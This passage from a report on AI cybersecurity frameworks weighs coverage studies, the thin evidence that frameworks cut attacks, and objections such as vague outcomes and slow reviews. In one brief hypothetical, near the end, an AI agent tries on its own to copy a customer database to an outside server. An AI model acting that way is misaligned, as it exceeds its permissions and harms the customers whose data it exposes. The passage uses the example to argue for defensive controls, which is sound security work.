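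Five researchers read each document line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it exactly as written. They recorded 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's guidance. Of those 78, 32 were about processes described in too little detail, 20 about ambiguous wording, 16 about the handling of sensitive data and 10 about controls that could not be enforced. For example, NIST does not define "acceptable limits", so two developers could set very different limits.

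The researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for the NIST text on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts then checked some of the concerns, taking an average of about 65 minutes each. After this check, the researchers excluded nine concerns about the NIST text because competent specialists could deal with them.

The study's best-known figure is the claim by Madhavan and colleagues, in the abstract, that NIST fails to address 69.23 per cent of identified risks. By their own definition, this is the share of their recorded concerns that they rated high or extremely high. It does not measure the share of all known AI risks that the AI RMF misses, because they had no independent list of risks to compare the document with. Their printed counts also give a lower figure, 62.8 per cent (49 of 78 concerns), and one of their tables attributes the 78 concerns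 to ALTAI instead of NIST.

The study also cannot show what happens when a company follows the AI RMF. Its examples of real harm include a 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem, which happened eight years before NIST published the framework. The list of vague phrases is still useful to anyone writing a policy, since a company can replace a phrase like "regular tracking" with a specific schedule, such as tracking every Monday.

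Starting from a list of threats is a better way to measure coverage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. A framework gets 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. Its coverage is the share of threats on which it scores at least 2.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest at 65.3 per cent, while MITRE's ATLAS catalogue scored 52.8 per cent and NIST's AI RMF 48.7 per cent. These scores mostly reflect indirect help. Even the OWASP guidance scored 3 on only 14.5 per cent of the threats, or about 28 of the 193. The method also gives every threat the same weight, so a framework could miss the most common attack, cover ten rare ones and still score well.

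All the guidance seems to share some gaps. *From Models to Services* (2026), which looks at models that customers use over the internet, compares seven groups of frameworks and regulations. None requires a supplier to let customers verify which model processed a request, although services sometimes deviate from the model they advertise. The washing-machine rental company, for example, could not prove from its nightly test conversations which model had answered.

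### Functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches

Coverage scores depend partly on how a framework is organised. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, described three approaches that AI developers could borrow from cybersecurity. It appeared in October 2023, before CSF 2.0 and most of the AI-specific guidance. The last column of the table adds later documents that roughly fit each approach.

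| Approach | Starting point | Main weakness | Later example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The activities that an organisation must carry out | Hard to prioritise activities or check which threats they cover | NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile |
| Lifecycle | The stages of building and running a system | Can omit activities that span every stage, such as protection against insiders | NIST's SP 800-218A |
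| Threat-based | The methods that attackers use | Ignores harm that nobody intended | Japan AISI's catalogue of attacks |

Ee and colleagues recommended using all three approaches but starting with the functional one, because the AI RMF was the most detailed material available. They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, and found gaps in governance, in pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and in post-release monitoring and incident response. This shows that a framework can help outsiders notice what a company's commitments leave out, even if nobody knows how much harm the missing measures would prevent.

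They also proposed a catalogue of detailed controls for frontier AI, comparable to SP 800-53. NIST's later control overlays, which are unfinished, would provide part of such a catalogue. They also wanted to catalogue attacks on AI models separately from attacks that use AI models, and the draft Cyber AI Profile later made a similar distinction between Secure and Thwart.

What each framework covers has not changed much. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) describes the AI RMF as a governance vocabulary that deliberately prescribes little, ATLAS as a catalogue of techniques without an assessment procedure, and OWASP's top ten as a list of vulnerabilities without a method for the whole lifecycle. Like several of these papers, *STRIDE-AI* proposes its own framework, and anyone proposing a new framework has a reason to find fault with the old ones. Still, the criticism is consistent with Ee and colleagues' expectation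 that no single framework would be enough.

### Evidence that frameworks reduce attacks

None of the coverage studies above compares how often attacks succeed against companies that do and don't use a framework, and none isolates attacks on AI systems. In their review of earlier research, McIntosh and colleagues cite several studies that found little empirical data on whether cybersecurity frameworks improve security. Supporters argue that frameworks raise awareness, give people a common language and collect agreed good practice, but frameworks could do all of this without reducing successful attacks.

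According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the software company SolarWinds held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 attestation (an auditor's report on a service provider's controls) throughout the period when attackers had compromised its software build system. The case shows that a certified company can suffer a serious breach, but certified companies might still have fewer breaches on average, and individual cases cannot show whether they do.

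Finding that average is difficult because companies choose whether to adopt a framework. Banks attract more attackers than small shops and are also more likely to use the CSF. Suppose that the CSF cuts the risk of a successful attack by a quarter in both industries, and that a researcher counts the companies attacked in one year:

| | With the CSF | Without the CSF |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 60 of 400 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
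| Shops | 3 of 100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All companies | 63 of 500 (12.6%) | 36 of 500 (7.2%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the CSF makes attacks more likely. If a wealthy company adopts the CSF and also hires excellent engineers, the researcher may make the opposite error and credit the CSF with the engineers' work. Comparing banks only with other banks removes the first error but not the second.

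Incomplete reporting is a further problem, because a company can report only the attacks it notices. If 100 companies suffer 20 successful attacks between them in a year and notice half, they record 10. If they then adopt a framework, improve their monitoring and suffer only 15 attacks the next year but notice 80 per cent of them, they record 12, even though they have become safer. The problem is probably worse for AI, because the theft of model weights is hard to notice.

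Companies also lack a common way to count AI incidents. The RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) calls for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI. Without them, one company might record a prompt injection as unauthorised access and another as a customer complaint. Attackers' use of AI is similarly difficult to track. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers can rarely be confident from incident reports that AI, rather than something unrelated, caused a trend.

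Comparing companies' maturity scores with their incident counts may not show whether the frameworks reduce harm. Companies usually score themselves, and a careful company may give itself a lower score than a careless one. The rental company would have marked its access permissions as satisfactory if it had not interviewed the engineer who knew they were not. Many companies also improve their security after an attack, so a researcher who compares this year's scores with last year's incidents could find that companies with higher scores had more attacks.

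Insurers are in a better position than most researchers to study whether security practices reduce harm, because they can compare a customer's answers about its security with its later claims. But a customer may exaggerate its security to get a lower premium, and the theft of a model will not appear in the claims if the policy does not cover it.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could recruit 60 companies with AI agents, help a randomly chosen half apply the draft Cyber AI Profile, and run the same 100 test attacks against all 60 companies' agents six months later. Random selection would keep differences between industries, such as banking and retail, from systematically biasing the comparison, and the testers would not have to rely on companies to report anything. The experiment would measure resistance to known attacks, not financial losses, and it would reveal little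 about theft of model weights by a foreign state. METI could run a similar experiment with the support service it is testing for smaller companies. If more companies apply than the service can help, METI could choose by lottery and compare the companies it helps with those it doesn't.

### Outcomes that are too general to test

Because there is so little evidence that the frameworks have an effect, much of the debate is about whether they could work in principle. A common complaint is that their outcomes are too general to test. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that the AI RMF and similar guidance lack a mechanism for turning evidence into reproducible results. Two assessors could read the same logs and disagree about whether a company had managed the risk. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) points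 out that the CSF's outcomes state what to achieve but not necessarily how, so the CSF is open to the same criticism.

The usual reply is that the details belong in controls and tests, such as those the travel company wrote for its rebooking agent, because a hospital and a games studio should not have to pass the same test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats the AI RMF's generality as a strength, because organisations can fit their evidence and controls to their sector and risk.

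This reply works for a company that wants to test itself, but not for a customer who wants to compare two suppliers, because if each supplier writes its own test, both will probably pass. Fixed rules would make the results comparable, but they produce the same result every time, even when the rules are wrong or out of date.

Adding a few fixed conditions to the general outcomes would be a reasonable compromise. Meserole (2026) suggests a good candidate in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum. In higher-risk uses, no single agent should be able to see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world all at once, because that combination raises the risk of a leak. An auditor could check this in any industry. The rule would make some agents less convenient, since an assistant that reads incoming mail and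 sends replies would fail the check.

### Reviews that are too slow

Another objection is that yearly reviews cannot keep up now that AI finds vulnerabilities so quickly. Meserole describes a steady trend. In 2024 an AI agent in a US government competition found and fixed a flaw in the widely used database SQLite. In spring 2025 Berkeley researchers used AI models to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that summer Google reported that its own agent had found about 20. Alston & Bird's *Five Risks GCs Should Know About Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's advice to company lawyers, warns that finding and exploiting a flaw once took skilled people weeks or months and can now take hours or minutes.

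The objection applies more to how companies use the frameworks than to the frameworks themselves. NIST and METI already ask for continuous work. Once a year, executives can set the rules for urgent fixes, as long as staff apply them every day.

The harder problem is capacity, which more frequent policy reviews would not increase. Suppose a hospital can install 40 urgent fixes a month and currently needs 30. If AI triples the number of vulnerabilities discovered, the hospital will need 90 fixes a month, and after six months 300 will be waiting. It will need more staff or better tools, and until it has them, a good way to decide what to fix first.

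Alston & Bird's criteria for this resemble those in Japan's May 2026 alert, but also include whether a fix exists and how critical the affected system is. The hospital cannot repair a supplier's software, but it can ask beforehand how long the supplier takes to release fixes, and it can disconnect a vulnerable system while it waits for one.

This objection applies more strongly to fixed deadlines and to the documents themselves. IPA's 14-day limit for fixing serious vulnerabilities can leave a system open to attack for two weeks if attackers have a working exploit on the first day. NIST is also slow, and was still reviewing comments on the Cyber AI Profile 11 months after the draft came out. A company should therefore treat published deadlines as a minimum standard and set shorter ones for systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

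### Harm from a secure system

A cybersecurity framework may also miss the harm a fully secure system causes when it behaves badly, such as an agent that tells a customer a recalled washing machine is safe. Meserole, whose organisation's members include the leading AI developers, considers established security controls the right foundation for AI. But he acknowledges that models can fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security approaches were not designed to handle.

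A company could achieve all 106 CSF outcomes without considering whether it should release its model. Under NIST's separate AI RMF, development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, until people can manage them sufficiently (*Affirmative safety*, 2024). However, the AI RMF is also voluntary, and *Affirmative safety* argues that it should not replace binding regulation.

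Security controls also limit some harm whatever its cause. If an agent tries to copy the customer database to an outside server, blocking connections to unapproved addresses will stop it whether an attacker tricked the agent or it acted on its own. Meserole similarly notes that predictable controls suit the environment an agent runs in and the tools it can use, even though the model itself is unpredictable.

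Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent harmful actions, such as deleting files or spending money. It doesn't prevent harmful advice, because a chatbot needs only permission to answer to tell a patient to take ten times the correct dose. Harm from permitted actions can also add up. An agent allowed to spend €200 per booking could waste that amount on each of a thousand bookings unless someone also caps the total.

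This objection is the hardest to answer from within cybersecurity, because more detailed controls and faster reviews would not correct the wrong dose. The hospital needs doctors to test the chatbot's answers before patients see them, and someone with the authority to withdraw the chatbot if its answers are not good enough.
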